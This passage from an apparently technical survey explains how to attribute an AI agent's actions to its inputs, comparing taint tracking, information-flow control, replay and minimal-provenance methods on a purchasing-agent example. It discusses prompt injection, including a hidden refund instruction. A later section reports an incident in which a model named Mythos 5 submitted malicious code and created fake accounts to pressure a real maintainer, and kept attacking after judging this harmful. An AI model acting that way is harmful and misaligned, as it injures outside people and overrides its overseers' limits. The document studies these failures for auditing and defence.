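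An auditor with a finished log can't use the random code, because the software has to insert it during the run. The second stage would link T7 to O18, but only because the argument "Vendor B" and the text "Vendor A's plant is flooded" share the word "Vendor". That is one of the argument's two words, so the ratio is 0.5 if the formula counts words. A ticket stating that Vendor C's invoice is late would match equally well.

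### A second model's prediction

If no text matches, as with T7 and the cancellation, NeuroTaint applies what the paper calls a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's result with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found". It then gives a language model a description of the original and altered contexts and has it predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

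In *Ghost in the Agent*, a second model acts as a judge for this step and predicts what the agent would do, without the agent being rerun. The printed prompt is written for such a judge, and the section on costs refers to an "auditor-side LLM", although one example describes the step as querying the agent again. The resulting link is therefore inferred, and its confidence score is the judge's own estimate. *AttriGuard* (2026) instead defines the influence of tool results on a call as the change in the call's log-probability under the agent's own model when the results' control over the agent is restricted.

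A judge can still be useful. The paper reports that queries averaged 457 tokens (word fragments) and that the whole audit added 0.25 seconds per run, so a company could check every run. But 457 tokens is only a few hundred words, and a log with a hundred tool calls would give the judge far more text to process.

NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time with the placeholder "No relevant information found" and has a judge predict whether the agent would still have acted. If the model needed both T7 and the stock figure to place O18, removing either should change the prediction, so both would count as influences. But if two tickets reported the same flood and either would have been enough, the judge could correctly predict each time that the agent would still have acted, and NeuroTaint would report neither ticket. The method also fails for an empty search, because replacing an empty result with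 the placeholder changes nothing.

### TaintBench

To test NeuroTaint, its developers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios, with 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from a source tool is meant to reach or influence a sink tool, while in the rest both tools may appear but no such flow is intended. Two of the developers reviewed every scenario template and finalized the labels before comparing any detectors. The developers ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and counted a flow as detected if the detector reported it in at least three runs.

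NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 intended flows and raised 16 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.928. The comparison system, FIDES, scored 0.522. FIDES is the label-tracking design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The harder groups of scenarios show where the two differed:

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
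| Source affects the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Content crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source and sink present, no flow | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| Same topic, no flow | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Answer available from training, no flow | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The same team designed the detector and the benchmark, and several groups of scenarios correspond directly to the detector's stages. For instance, fifteen scenarios test whether an exact token reaches the sink. On two existing benchmarks, the two systems had nearly equal F1 scores: 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of one, and 0.760 each on the other. These results don't independently support the large gap on TaintBench, but they also can't show which system traces flows better, because both benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of flows.

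The labels also describe what a scenario is meant to do, regardless of what happens in a given run. When the developers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of intended flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They explain that stronger models may stop before reaching the sink. Such a run contains no flow to find, but the benchmark still counts a miss. Conversely, an agent might call a tool for unrelated reasons in a scenario designed to show influence, and the benchmark would then count a report of influence as correct even though none occurred.

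The count of 16 false alarms may also be too low because, according to the paper, "safe-control policies" use a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If this means that scenarios without a flow ran under the stricter threshold, the detector's settings depended on the correct answer.

### FIDES and the missing baseline

The FIDES baseline's F1 score of 0.522 is strangely low. A detector that reported a flow in every scenario would score 0.667, finding all 200 flows and raising 200 false alarms. FIDES reported no flows on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a failed connection to the software than a weakness of label tracking. Excluding those four would raise its score to only about 0.58.

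The original design labels each response with everything in the context, so it should catch every influence within a single run, including T7's influence on the cancellation. The baseline missed 23 of the 40 scenarios in which a source affected the choice of action. However, *Ghost in the Agent* describes the baseline as looking for a path from a source tool to a sink tool, which seems narrower than labelling the whole context. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the original design would work.

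*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES, which uses such labels, is available as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework. FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted, so if the wholesaler forgot to label read_ticket, T7 would not be marked as untrusted. Once the model has read an untrusted item, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone explicitly drops the item.

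An auditor also can't tell from a two-valued label which ticket was responsible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* allows a more informative label, the set of people who could have written the data. Combining two items merges their sets, much as lineage merges sets of rows. O18's label would then include T7's author and everyone who could have written anything else in the context.

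FIDES can also shorten the list by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores T7 in a variable, and a separate model with no tools reads it and answers a fixed question, such as whether the ticket reports a vendor out of action. A yes-or-no answer is labeled as carrying at most one bit of information, which a company may decide is safe enough to act on. This is a sensible way to limit hidden instructions, but one bit is enough to decide between Vendor A and Vendor B, so the auditor can't judge the text's influence on the order by how much information passed through.

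### What a match in meaning can show

NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sink concerned the same topic but had no connection. The benchmark contains few such cases, so they had little effect on the overall score. A purchasing agent's log would contain many, since nearly every ticket, order and email concerns vendors, stock or deliveries. If all 200 scenarios without a flow had been like this and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, only 48% of its reports would have been correct.

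Even an exact match may be a coincidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that one charge was $49.99. This doesn't establish the amount of another charge, even if that charge is also $49.99. In the wholesaler's run, O17 and O18 were both for 200 units. The model may have copied the quantity from the old order, or it may have subtracted the 40 units in stock from a target of 240. Both give 200, so comparing the numbers can't show which the model did.

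Similarity also doesn't show whether one text influenced the other, or in which direction. The email and ticket T7 could be similar because the agent reworded the ticket, or because both drew on the same weather report. The order of events rules out some explanations, but not a shared source. And when a ticket's content affects only which tool the agent chooses, the resulting action may not resemble the ticket.

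*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has a model judge dependence and repetition separately. For each event in a failed run, the model answers four multiple-choice questions about which earlier event the event depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, and "none" is always an option. The software keeps a link if its probability is at least 0.3. *BLADE* describes these links as plausible relations, not verified causes. Since the probabilities for one question can't add up to more than 1, at most three earlier events can pass the threshold, so a conclusion that rested on four facts would always lose the link to at least one of them.

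They then check how the later event used the earlier one. In one of their cases, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. The agent's answer depends on the program's output even though the two differ, and comparing the texts might show only a partial match.

In tests on 1,228 failed runs, dependency links alone gave uneven help in locating the decisive error. Adding the checks on how agents used their sources raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues measured this. Shuffling the links and findings between pairs of events lowered accuracy, so they contained some information about the failure. In Zhao's similar test, rewiring links drawn from logged access made no difference. But finding the step that caused a failure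 is easier to check than influence, because it doesn't require every link to be right.

### Which method finds which link

The methods differ mainly in how many links they draw. Foreign keys and repeated values give short lists of links, with some missing, while read sets, slices and labels on the context give long lists. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program before it runs and deliberately draws too many links, adding one whenever an agent writes to a shared memory object that another reads. *AgentLoupe* (2026) passes labels between processes, files and network connections inside the operating system, so it can follow effects outside the agent's own log. The paper does not measure how many links this method misses or wrongly adds.

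The table assumes a complete log and a correct list of sources and sinks for NeuroTaint. "Whole context" means that the read sets, slices and labels cover everything the model received.

| Link | Foreign keys | Repeated values | Whole context | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content restated in other words | no | no | yes | usually |
| Input that decides which tool the agent calls | no | no | yes | usually, as a prediction |
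| Note used in a later run | no | only if an identifier survives | only if tracking continues across runs | usually |
| Empty search taken as a reason | no | no | yes | no |
| Fact that the agent never looked up | no | no | no | no |
| Conclusion from several items | no | only items with copied values | all items, but not how they combine | tests each item separately |
| Two actions from one plan | no link | false link if they share a value | false link if the model read the first result | doesn't test links between sinks |
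| Knowledge from training | no | no | no | no, and may credit a similar document |

A "yes" in the "whole context" column means only that the list includes the right item. NeuroTaint can produce a shorter list, but for the cancellation of O17 it relies on a judge's prediction of what the agent would have done without ticket T7. The wholesaler could check that prediction by running the agent's own model on the same context with the ticket removed.

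## Testing dependence by removing something and running the model again

To find out whether the agent cancelled order O17 because of ticket T7, the wholesaler can restore the model's context from step 3, remove the ticket and run the same model again. If the model now leaves the order open, that one run is only weak evidence, because the model might occasionally leave the order open even with the ticket in place.

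### Comparing two sets of runs

When chance is involved, dependence is a difference between two probability distributions. Let c be the original context, c′ the same context without T7, and P(a | c) the probability that the model takes action a when it receives c. The ticket's effect on the action is

P(a | c) − P(a | c′)

and the cancellation depended on T7 if this difference is above zero. A tester estimates both probabilities by running each version many times.

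Suppose the model cancels O17 in 20 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none of 20 without it. By a common 95% confidence interval, the true cancellation rate could be as low as 84% with the ticket and as high as 16% without it, so the ticket clearly made a difference. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 90%, a tester needs about 190 runs of each version, and for a fall from 97% to 96.9%, about 460,000. In practice, the test detects only large influences, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

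Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Beyond Skill Evolution* to find out whether an agent failed because its software managed the context badly. They keep everything before one decision fixed, edit only the text the model sees at that decision, and compare repeated samples from both versions. They avoid rerunning the whole task because that takes more computation and is harder to interpret, since later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. But the local comparison covers only what the model would have done next.

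Other researchers check whether a single rerun changes the outcome. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that gave wrong answers to questions about proteins. A second agent replaces false claims in the failed run with corrections, and the original agent continues from there. If the final answer changes from wrong to right, the method certifies the false claims it replaced as the root cause. It repaired 65 of 141 failed runs.

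This rule doesn't account for how often the agent would have recovered without any edit, and the second agent keeps trying new edits until one works or its budget runs out. If an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time, ten reruns with useless edits would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Some of the 65 certified causes may therefore come from reruns that succeeded by chance.

### The smallest input that gives the same answer

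A tester can also remove as much as possible without changing the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) does this for questions about documents. One use is a database of police records, for which journalists need the names of officers who used force. A model can find a name in a 35-page file, but somebody has to check it, and a short list of the sentences behind the answer would save them from reading the whole file.

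Their system, BLIP, treats a text T as a series of sentences. When model L receives T and a question Q, it gives an answer A. Three definitions follow:

- A *verifiable provenance* is a selection of sentences, in their original order, from which L gives an answer equivalent to A.
- It is *minimal* if leaving out any single sentence changes the answer.
- It is *strictly minimal* if no smaller selection from within it gives the answer.

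Two answers count as equivalent if they are identical or if a language model judges that they mean the same thing, as with "2012" and "year 2012". On 2,000 test pairs, these judgments were correct about 94% of the time.

A text of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, far too many to try. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text is feasible but slow. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, it took more than two hours and over 100 times the cost of asking the original question. BLIP saves most of this by discarding large parts of the text first:

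1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the answer reappears. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search for the number needed.
3. It goes through the surviving sentences from last to first and deletes any that the answer doesn't need. After a successful deletion it tries to delete two sentences at once, then four, and returns to one when an attempt fails.
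4. It repeats the third step until a complete pass deletes nothing.

Working backward saves money because successive prompts begin with the same text, which providers process at a discount. On five sets of documents, the recommended version kept an average of 3% to 11% of the text and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

A minimal selection resembles a minimal witness in a database, except that adding text may change the model's answer. Lin and colleagues tested this by taking a minimal selection for each question, enlarging it 100 times with other sentences chosen at random from the same document, and checking whether the answer stayed the same. On average, it did in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the model.

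Their table labels these figures as percentages of tasks in which no addition overturns the answer, but the method they describe averages over sampled additions. If 90 of the 100 additions to each task left its answer unchanged, the average would be 90%, but no task would meet the table's condition. The true share of tasks that meet it can't be higher than the reported figures and may be much lower.

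A weaker condition matters more for the search. It requires only that the small selection can be expanded to the full text by adding one sentence at a time, in some order, without changing the answer at any step. By the paper's estimate, 97% to 99% of tasks meet this condition, and for these a minimal selection is also strictly minimal. For other tasks, the search can stop too early. In the paper's example, a text has four sentences, and only the full text, the first three sentences together, and the first sentence alone reproduce the answer. BLIP deletes the fourth sentence, finds that it can't delete any other without changing the answer, and returns three sentences when the first would have been enough.

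Anyone with access to the model can check BLIP's result by asking the question again with only the selected sentences. Passages that a model names as its sources often fail this check. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash which sentences their answers came from, the named sentences reproduced the answer in 65%, 74% and 53% of cases, respectively. These models are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

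A selection can be enough to reproduce the answer even if the model didn't use it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a scientific paper was published, and a different paper in its reference list happens to have the same year. In another, the question is the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, and the number 3 alone reproduces the answer. Such coincidences are more likely with yes-or-no questions, which made up 71% of the questions in the set of legal contracts.

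The model is also choosing between two answers, Vendor A and Vendor B. Suppose it picks Vendor B 97% of the time with the ticket and 55% without it. BLIP compares the most probable answers, and Vendor B is the most probable in both cases, so BLIP could leave T7 out even though the ticket raised the probability of Vendor B by 42 percentage points. The auditor would need the removal test to discover that increase.

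### Redrawing one step

BLIP examines one answer to one question, while an agent makes a series of decisions. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the whole run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for producing each one from those before it. A tester can override one variable and let the rules produce everything that follows. The variables here are the contexts, the model's actions, the tool results and a score for the final outcome. The software offers five ways to intervene at a chosen step:

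| Operation | What it does | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model chooses again from the same context | See whether it cancels O17 again |
| Force an action | Replaces the model's choice | Leave O17 open |
| Replace a result | Changes what a tool returned | Make T7 report a flood at Vendor C |
| Edit the context | Changes the earlier history | Take out the standing instruction |
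| Swap the model | Uses another model from this step on | See whether a different model orders from Vendor B |

After the intervention, the agent continues the run to the end many times, and the software reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

Shah uses resampling to find the step that caused a failure. In the paper's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carried out a decision the model had made one step earlier, so a developer fixing the agent needs to find that decision.

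Early steps can look important in this test even when they aren't. Suppose the bad outcome is the cancellation of O17. The agent always reads the ticket and checks the stock, and then cancels the order in 60% of runs. Redrawing each of the five steps in turn would give:

| Step redrawn | Runs in which the agent cancels O17 |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the ticket | 60% |
| 2. Check the stock | 60% |
| 3. Cancel O17 | 60% |
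| 4. Place O18 | 100% |
| 5. Send the email | 100% |

Redrawing step 1 lowers the rate by 40 percentage points, even though the agent opens the same ticket again. The rate falls because the agent also redraws every later step, including the decision at step 3. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table, that is step 3, the last point at which another choice could have saved the order.

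The rule is reliable only if the tester makes enough runs. With only a few, the interval for step 3 might include zero by chance, and the software would identify an earlier step as the cause.

Resampling has a more serious problem if the model always cancels O17 after reading ticket T7. Resampling any step then gives the same result, so no step shows an effect, even though the ticket may have completely determined the action. Resampling finds decisions that could have gone differently by chance. To test whether the action depended on the ticket, the auditor has to change the ticket, which the third operation in the list allows.

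### Sharing responsibility between steps

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. The effects measured by redrawing one step at a time then don't sum to the total effect, so Causal Agent Replay also computes Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the steps could join.

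Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if both of two steps go wrong. When redrawn, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3. Let v be the probability of failure when some steps stay as they were and the rest get a new draw:

- v(neither kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(one kept) = 0.3
- v(both kept) = 1

A step that joins first raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, which adds 0.21. A step that joins second raises it from 0.3 to 1, which adds 0.7. Each step therefore averages 0.455, and the two together account for the full rise of 0.91. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step, because the later one is redrawn too, and 0.7 for the later step. These add up to 1.61, which exceeds the full rise of 0.91.

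The test shows that the software does the arithmetic correctly when the answer is known, but the validation used only small synthetic models in which Shah had planted the causes. The demonstrations used mocked tools that return reproducible results, and the paper excludes real tools with side effects from its scope.

Unlike independent draws, the steps in a real run can also depend on earlier steps. To compute a Shapley value for the wholesaler's run, the software would have to keep the cancellation of O17 while redrawing the stock check. If the agent skipped the check in the redraw, it would be cancelling an order whose number it had never seen.

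The number of groups doubles with every step, from 32 for five steps to more than a million for twenty, and each group needs many runs. Causal Agent Replay therefore samples a limited number of orders and reports an interval around the result.

### Two tickets about the same flood

Suppose a second ticket, T8, also reports that Vendor A is down, and the agent read both tickets before cancelling O17. Removing either ticket alone doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough, but the model would have left the order open if both had been missing. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and NeuroTaint's judge misses it too.

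Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation handles such cases by letting the tester change some other facts, within limits, before asking whether the outcome depends on the item in question. Once T8 is gone, removing T7 changes the outcome, so T7 was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was T8. In Halpern's later version, the tester may only hold other facts as they were, so the cause is the pair of tickets, and each ticket is part of it.

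Alexandra Meliou and colleagues adapted the idea to databases and added a measure called responsibility. If m is the smallest number of other rows that somebody has to delete before the result depends on a given row, that row's responsibility is

1 / (1 + m)

Each of the two tickets has m = 1, so each has a responsibility of one half. With three such tickets, each would have a responsibility of one third. An item whose removal alone changes the result has a responsibility of 1.

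Responsibility and Shapley values agree in the case of the two tickets, but they differ if the model needed both. This could happen if it acts only on a confirmed report:

| | Either ticket is enough | The model needs both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Without T7 | still cancels | doesn't cancel |
| Without T8 | still cancels | doesn't cancel |
| Without both | doesn't cancel | doesn't cancel |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
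| Responsibility of each | 1/2 | 1 |

The auditor needs to know which column applies. If T7 is false and T8 is true, the agent would have cancelled O17 anyway in the first case but not in the second. The auditor can tell the two cases apart from the responsibilities, but not from the Shapley values, which are the same in both.

In a database, the provenance polynomial gives these numbers directly. It is t + u for alternative tickets and t · u for joint ones. With a model, a tester has to find them by removing combinations of items. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) describe ContextCite, a method that removes random groups of items from the context and fits a simple formula to the results. They note that this can reveal redundant items that single removals miss.

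The number of model calls rises quickly if the tester tries every combination. A context with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, and running the model 20 times without each pair takes 99,000 calls. An auditor with a specific suspicion can use far fewer calls by removing everything about Vendor A's plant at once, then returning the items one by one to see which of them restores the cancellation.

BLIP would instead keep one of the two duplicate tickets and delete the other as unnecessary, so an auditor might think the model had relied on a single report. Lin and colleagues therefore added a search for several minimal selections. It repeatedly splits the text in half and first explores the parts most likely to reproduce the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to find every minimal selection.

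### A ticket the agent never opened

Now suppose T8 was still unread in the queue when the agent cancelled O17, so T8 had no influence on the cancellation. But if the tester removes T7 and lets the agent run to the end, the agent opens T8 next, reads about the flood there and cancels the order a minute later, so T7 appears to have made no difference.

This is preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. Halpern and Pearl's theory gives the expected answer, that T7 was a cause, if the tester holds fixed the fact that the agent never opened T8. Under that condition, removing T7 saves the order.

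Li and colleagues' local test gives the same answer without a special rule. It replays only the decision at step 3, where the context contains T7 but not T8. Without T7, the model would call read_ticket(T8) instead of cancel_order(O17), and the tester would record a changed action. Causal Agent Replay would instead run to the end and show an unchanged outcome.

An auditor needs the local result to explain the cancellation, which it correctly attributes to T7, and the full result to work out how much the false ticket harmed the wholesaler. Correcting T7 alone, even in time, would not have saved the order with Vendor A. If T8 was true, the wholesaler would have lost the order anyway, and if T8 repeated T7's mistake, it would have needed correcting too.

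### What to put in the ticket's place

"Without T7" can mean several things, and each version of the context answers a different question:

| Change to the context | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the call to read_ticket and its result | Would the agent have cancelled O17 if it had opened no ticket? |
| Keep the call but return an empty ticket | Would it have done so if the ticket had been blank? |
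| Return "Vendor C's plant is flooded" | Would it have done so if the ticket had named another vendor's plant? |

The third version suits the wholesaler best if somebody confused Vendor A's plant with Vendor C's. A blank ticket is unusual, so the model might stop to look for the missing text. A tester who counted that as a changed action would be measuring the model's reaction to the blank.

Later contexts are harder to edit. By step 4, when the agent placed order O18, the context also contained the cancellation of O17 and perhaps a remark by the model that Vendor A was flooded. If the tester deletes only the ticket, that remark may still mention the flood. Deleting the remark too still leaves an unexplained cancelled order with Vendor A, which might be reason enough to try Vendor B. A cleaner test would correct the ticket at step 1 and let the agent run forward, but the runs would vary more.

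BLIP removes so much text that it may change the meaning of what is left. It keeps the remaining sentences in their original order to reduce this risk. But a selection could still include "Vendor A's plant is flooded" and omit a later sentence that retracted the report.

### Restoring the original conditions

Even if the context is exactly right, the model may behave differently when run again. Many models have a temperature setting, and at zero they always choose the most probable next token, which in theory makes the output repeatable. Shah explains that hosted models still vary, because the way a server groups requests affects the order of its calculations and therefore the rounding errors. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting. A model that runs locally, handles one request at a time and starts from a fixed random seed can repeat its output exactly.

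Lin and colleagues measured this variation by asking each question 50 times at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the documents, the most common answer accounted for 93% to 99% of the runs when they compared the wording, and for 97% to 99.8% when a model compared the meaning. That is consistent enough for a single answer, but if each step of an agent's run had a 99% chance of repeating, a run of 100 steps would repeat in full only 37% of the time. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the originals, and an auditor should check this figure before interpreting a changed outcome.

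The tools also have to return to the state they were in during the original run. Liu and Li point out that a text log can't restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or return an outside service to its earlier state, so a faithful replay needs snapshots of the environment. The wholesaler would have to run its agent on a copy of that morning's database and disconnect the email tool, or the customer would get an email about a delay with every replay. If the provider had since withdrawn the model, the wholesaler could test only a different one.

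### Judging a repair without running it

Because replay is expensive, some methods have a language model estimate its result. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, such as "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" A model labels the earlier steps by their role in the error. In this example, the agent assumed the value 40 at step 5, reused it at step 12 and presented a wrong result at step 20, so step 5 is the origin. The software connects the steps in a graph and weights each link by how strongly the error passed along it.

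The model then proposes up to four repairs. For each combination of up to three repairs, the software deletes the repaired steps from the graph and calculates how much of the connection to the complaint is gone. A combination counts as workable if at least 80% is gone and the model rates the repair as sufficient. SIRCA calls these deletions "static interventions", but they change only the graph, and the agent is never run again. The result is therefore no more reliable than the links and scores the model supplied.

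The usual test for such methods is Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs in which each run has one step marked as the decisive error. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best method in the benchmark's original 2025 paper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, SIRCA found the exact step in 44.4% of the benchmark's 126 shorter runs. Jiang and colleagues also tried it with five different models:

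| Runs | Average of five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 126 shorter runs | 43.97% | 51.59% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| 58 longer runs | 26.90% | 31.03% (Kimi K3) |

This is a large improvement in a year, but the best model still missed the marked step in nearly half of the shorter runs and more than two thirds of the longer ones. More capable models weren't consistently better at finding that step.

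Who&When accepts only one step per run as the correct answer, so it can't test cases in which two steps share responsibility. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 runs from telecommunications work in which an error could have several causes. SIRCA found 36% of the marked causes on average, and about 80% of the steps it named were wrong. An auditor could use a list like this to decide which steps to replay first, but should not reverse an order because of it.

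### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used replay to investigate an incident in one of its tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 during which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

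Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" during the test, so it may have attacked because it thought the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing what the model knew. They went back to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code and produced a summary of its work so far, as agent software does when the context is nearly full. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person, unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

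The model continued from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results, so the model's actions could not affect anyone. In separate runs, the investigators asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked, and did so in every sample even with 16 edits. When the investigators also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

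The prohibition lowered the rate from 100% to 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 30%. The evidence about the maintainer changed the model's answers but had no visible effect on its actions. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, the edits should have stopped it in at least some runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model was engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete the task shapes the conclusions. As evidence, they note that the clearly invalid arguments they found in the model's answers always favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. But as in the two-ticket problem, the belief that nobody real would suffer and the pressure to finish the task may each have been enough to cause the attack. If so, removing only the belief would change nothing. To separate the effects of the two, a tester would also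 have to reduce the pressure, for example by offering the model a legitimate way to finish.

The replays began when the model was about to submit the code, and its summary presumably described the plan. They show that new evidence didn't stop an attack already under way, but not whether it would have prevented the model from planning one. In a separate set of 100 simulated security challenges, Mythos 5 started from a summary of failed attempts and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples.

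The investigators took care to keep their edits compatible with one another, but the prohibition contradicted other parts of the summary, and in one of the three attacking runs the model reasoned about the contradiction. They also note that such a rule would normally appear in the developer's or user's instructions. The 12% rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would ignore a rule that appeared there.

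Most of the other models in the replay experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. It more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so the investigators couldn't tell how much of its restraint would carry over to real use. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it too often suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

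## What influenced a decision and what justifies it

If the wholesaler removes ticket T7 from the context and the model then stays with Vendor A, the auditor learns that T7 influenced order O18. The auditor must also decide whether to keep the order, which depends on whether anything justifies it. An item justifies a claim or an action if it gives evidential support for it, even if the agent never read the item.

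### A false ticket and an unread policy

T7 influenced O18 without supporting it. Vendor A's plant was never flooded, so the report gives the wholesaler no reason to buy elsewhere.

An item can also support an action without influencing it. Suppose the wholesaler has a policy that at least a quarter of each product must come from a second vendor every year, and all of this year's P has so far come from Vendor A. The policy is a good reason to order 200 units from Vendor B. But the agent never opened it, and its text never reached the model any other way, so the policy did not influence O18.

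An auditor who asked only what influenced O18 would trace it to a false ticket and might cancel an order that the wholesaler needs anyway. If the auditor instead looked only for support, they would find the policy and approve the order, and might never notice that the agent cancels orders because of a single unchecked ticket.

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, T7's status also changes over time. Their test is whether an item's content, taken as given, gives enough warrant for the claim or action. "Vendor A's plant is flooded" is a good reason to order from Vendor B, so T7 passes until somebody records the correction. To decide whether the agent was at fault, the auditor therefore has to judge whether it had a good reason on the morning of the run, but deciding whether to keep the order depends on whether a good reason remains now.

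### Nine relations in four families

Wang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's trace into nine relations, grouped into four families by the kind of evidence that establishes them. Each relation can have only certain origins (recorded, inferred or declared).

| Family | Relation | Example | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | The second-vendor policy is a good reason for O18 | inferred, declared |
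| | Contradict | T7 and a statement that Vendor A's plant is dry can't both be true | inferred, declared |
| | Invalidate | Vendor A's statement removes the basis for the claim that it can't deliver | inferred, declared |
| Content derivation | Derive | The email's "two-day delay" restates Vendor B's delivery time | inferred, declared |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | Without T7, the agent would not have cancelled O17 | recorded, inferred |
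| | Depend-on | Without T7, the new order would have named Vendor A | inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software put T7 in the context for step 4 | recorded |
| | Generate | Step 4 created O18 | recorded |
| | Update | O17's status "cancelled" replaced its earlier status | recorded, inferred |

Anyone can judge whether one item supports another by reading both, without access to the agent. But they need a threshold for how good a reason has to be. Wang and colleagues want reviewers to set that threshold in advance, because otherwise nobody can reproduce their verdicts.

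An action, unlike a claim, has no text to compare with the item, so somebody first has to write the action's precondition, the statement that has to be true for the action to be justified. The reviewer then compares the item with that statement. The second-vendor policy supports order O18 if the precondition is "the wholesaler has reason to buy 200 units of P from Vendor B", but not if it is "Vendor A can't deliver P".

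A new item invalidates an old claim only if it contradicts the claim, comes later, and has a source with at least as much authority as the claim's basis. An anonymous message that the plant is dry would contradict T7, but it wouldn't invalidate the claim that the agent based on T7. That would take something like a statement from Vendor A. An invalidated claim stays in the graph, so an auditor can still see what the agent relied on.

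A text derives from any text it reworks. Even a mistaken summary of a ticket derives from the ticket, although the ticket doesn't support it. Establishing a causal link requires a removal test, unless the software starts the step by a fixed rule, such as retrying after an error. The log shows most procedural links directly.

According to Wang and colleagues, no amount of detail in a log will give an auditor a "depend-on" or "support" link. They therefore recommend that a company log each step, then spend the rest of its budget on the means to replay runs and on an agreed procedure for human judgments.

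Recording the origin of each link also lets an auditor check citations. If the agent cites T7 as its reason for O18, the graph gets a declared support link. A reviewer who agrees adds an inferred support link. A declared link that no reviewer confirms is a citation error. The second-vendor policy is the opposite case, because it supports O18 but the agent didn't cite it.

Nobody has yet measured how well a system can draw all nine relations. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that supplies correct answers for more than one relation. Citation benchmarks label support, while benchmarks for tracking untrusted data label influence, so a system that does well on one kind may do poorly on the other.

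### Truth maintenance systems

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system (TMS), which stores a program's reasons for its conclusions. The TMS works alongside a problem solver, a program that draws conclusions from explicit rules. Each time the problem solver draws a conclusion, it gives the TMS a justification, which lists the statements the conclusion is based on.

With the two purchasing rules from the section on provenance semirings, the justifications for O18 would be:

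```
Vendor A is down   because   T7 is accurate
use Vendor B       because   Vendor A is down, Vendor B is certified,
                             Vendor B supplies P
use Vendor B       because   a manager ordered the switch
place O18          because   use Vendor B
```

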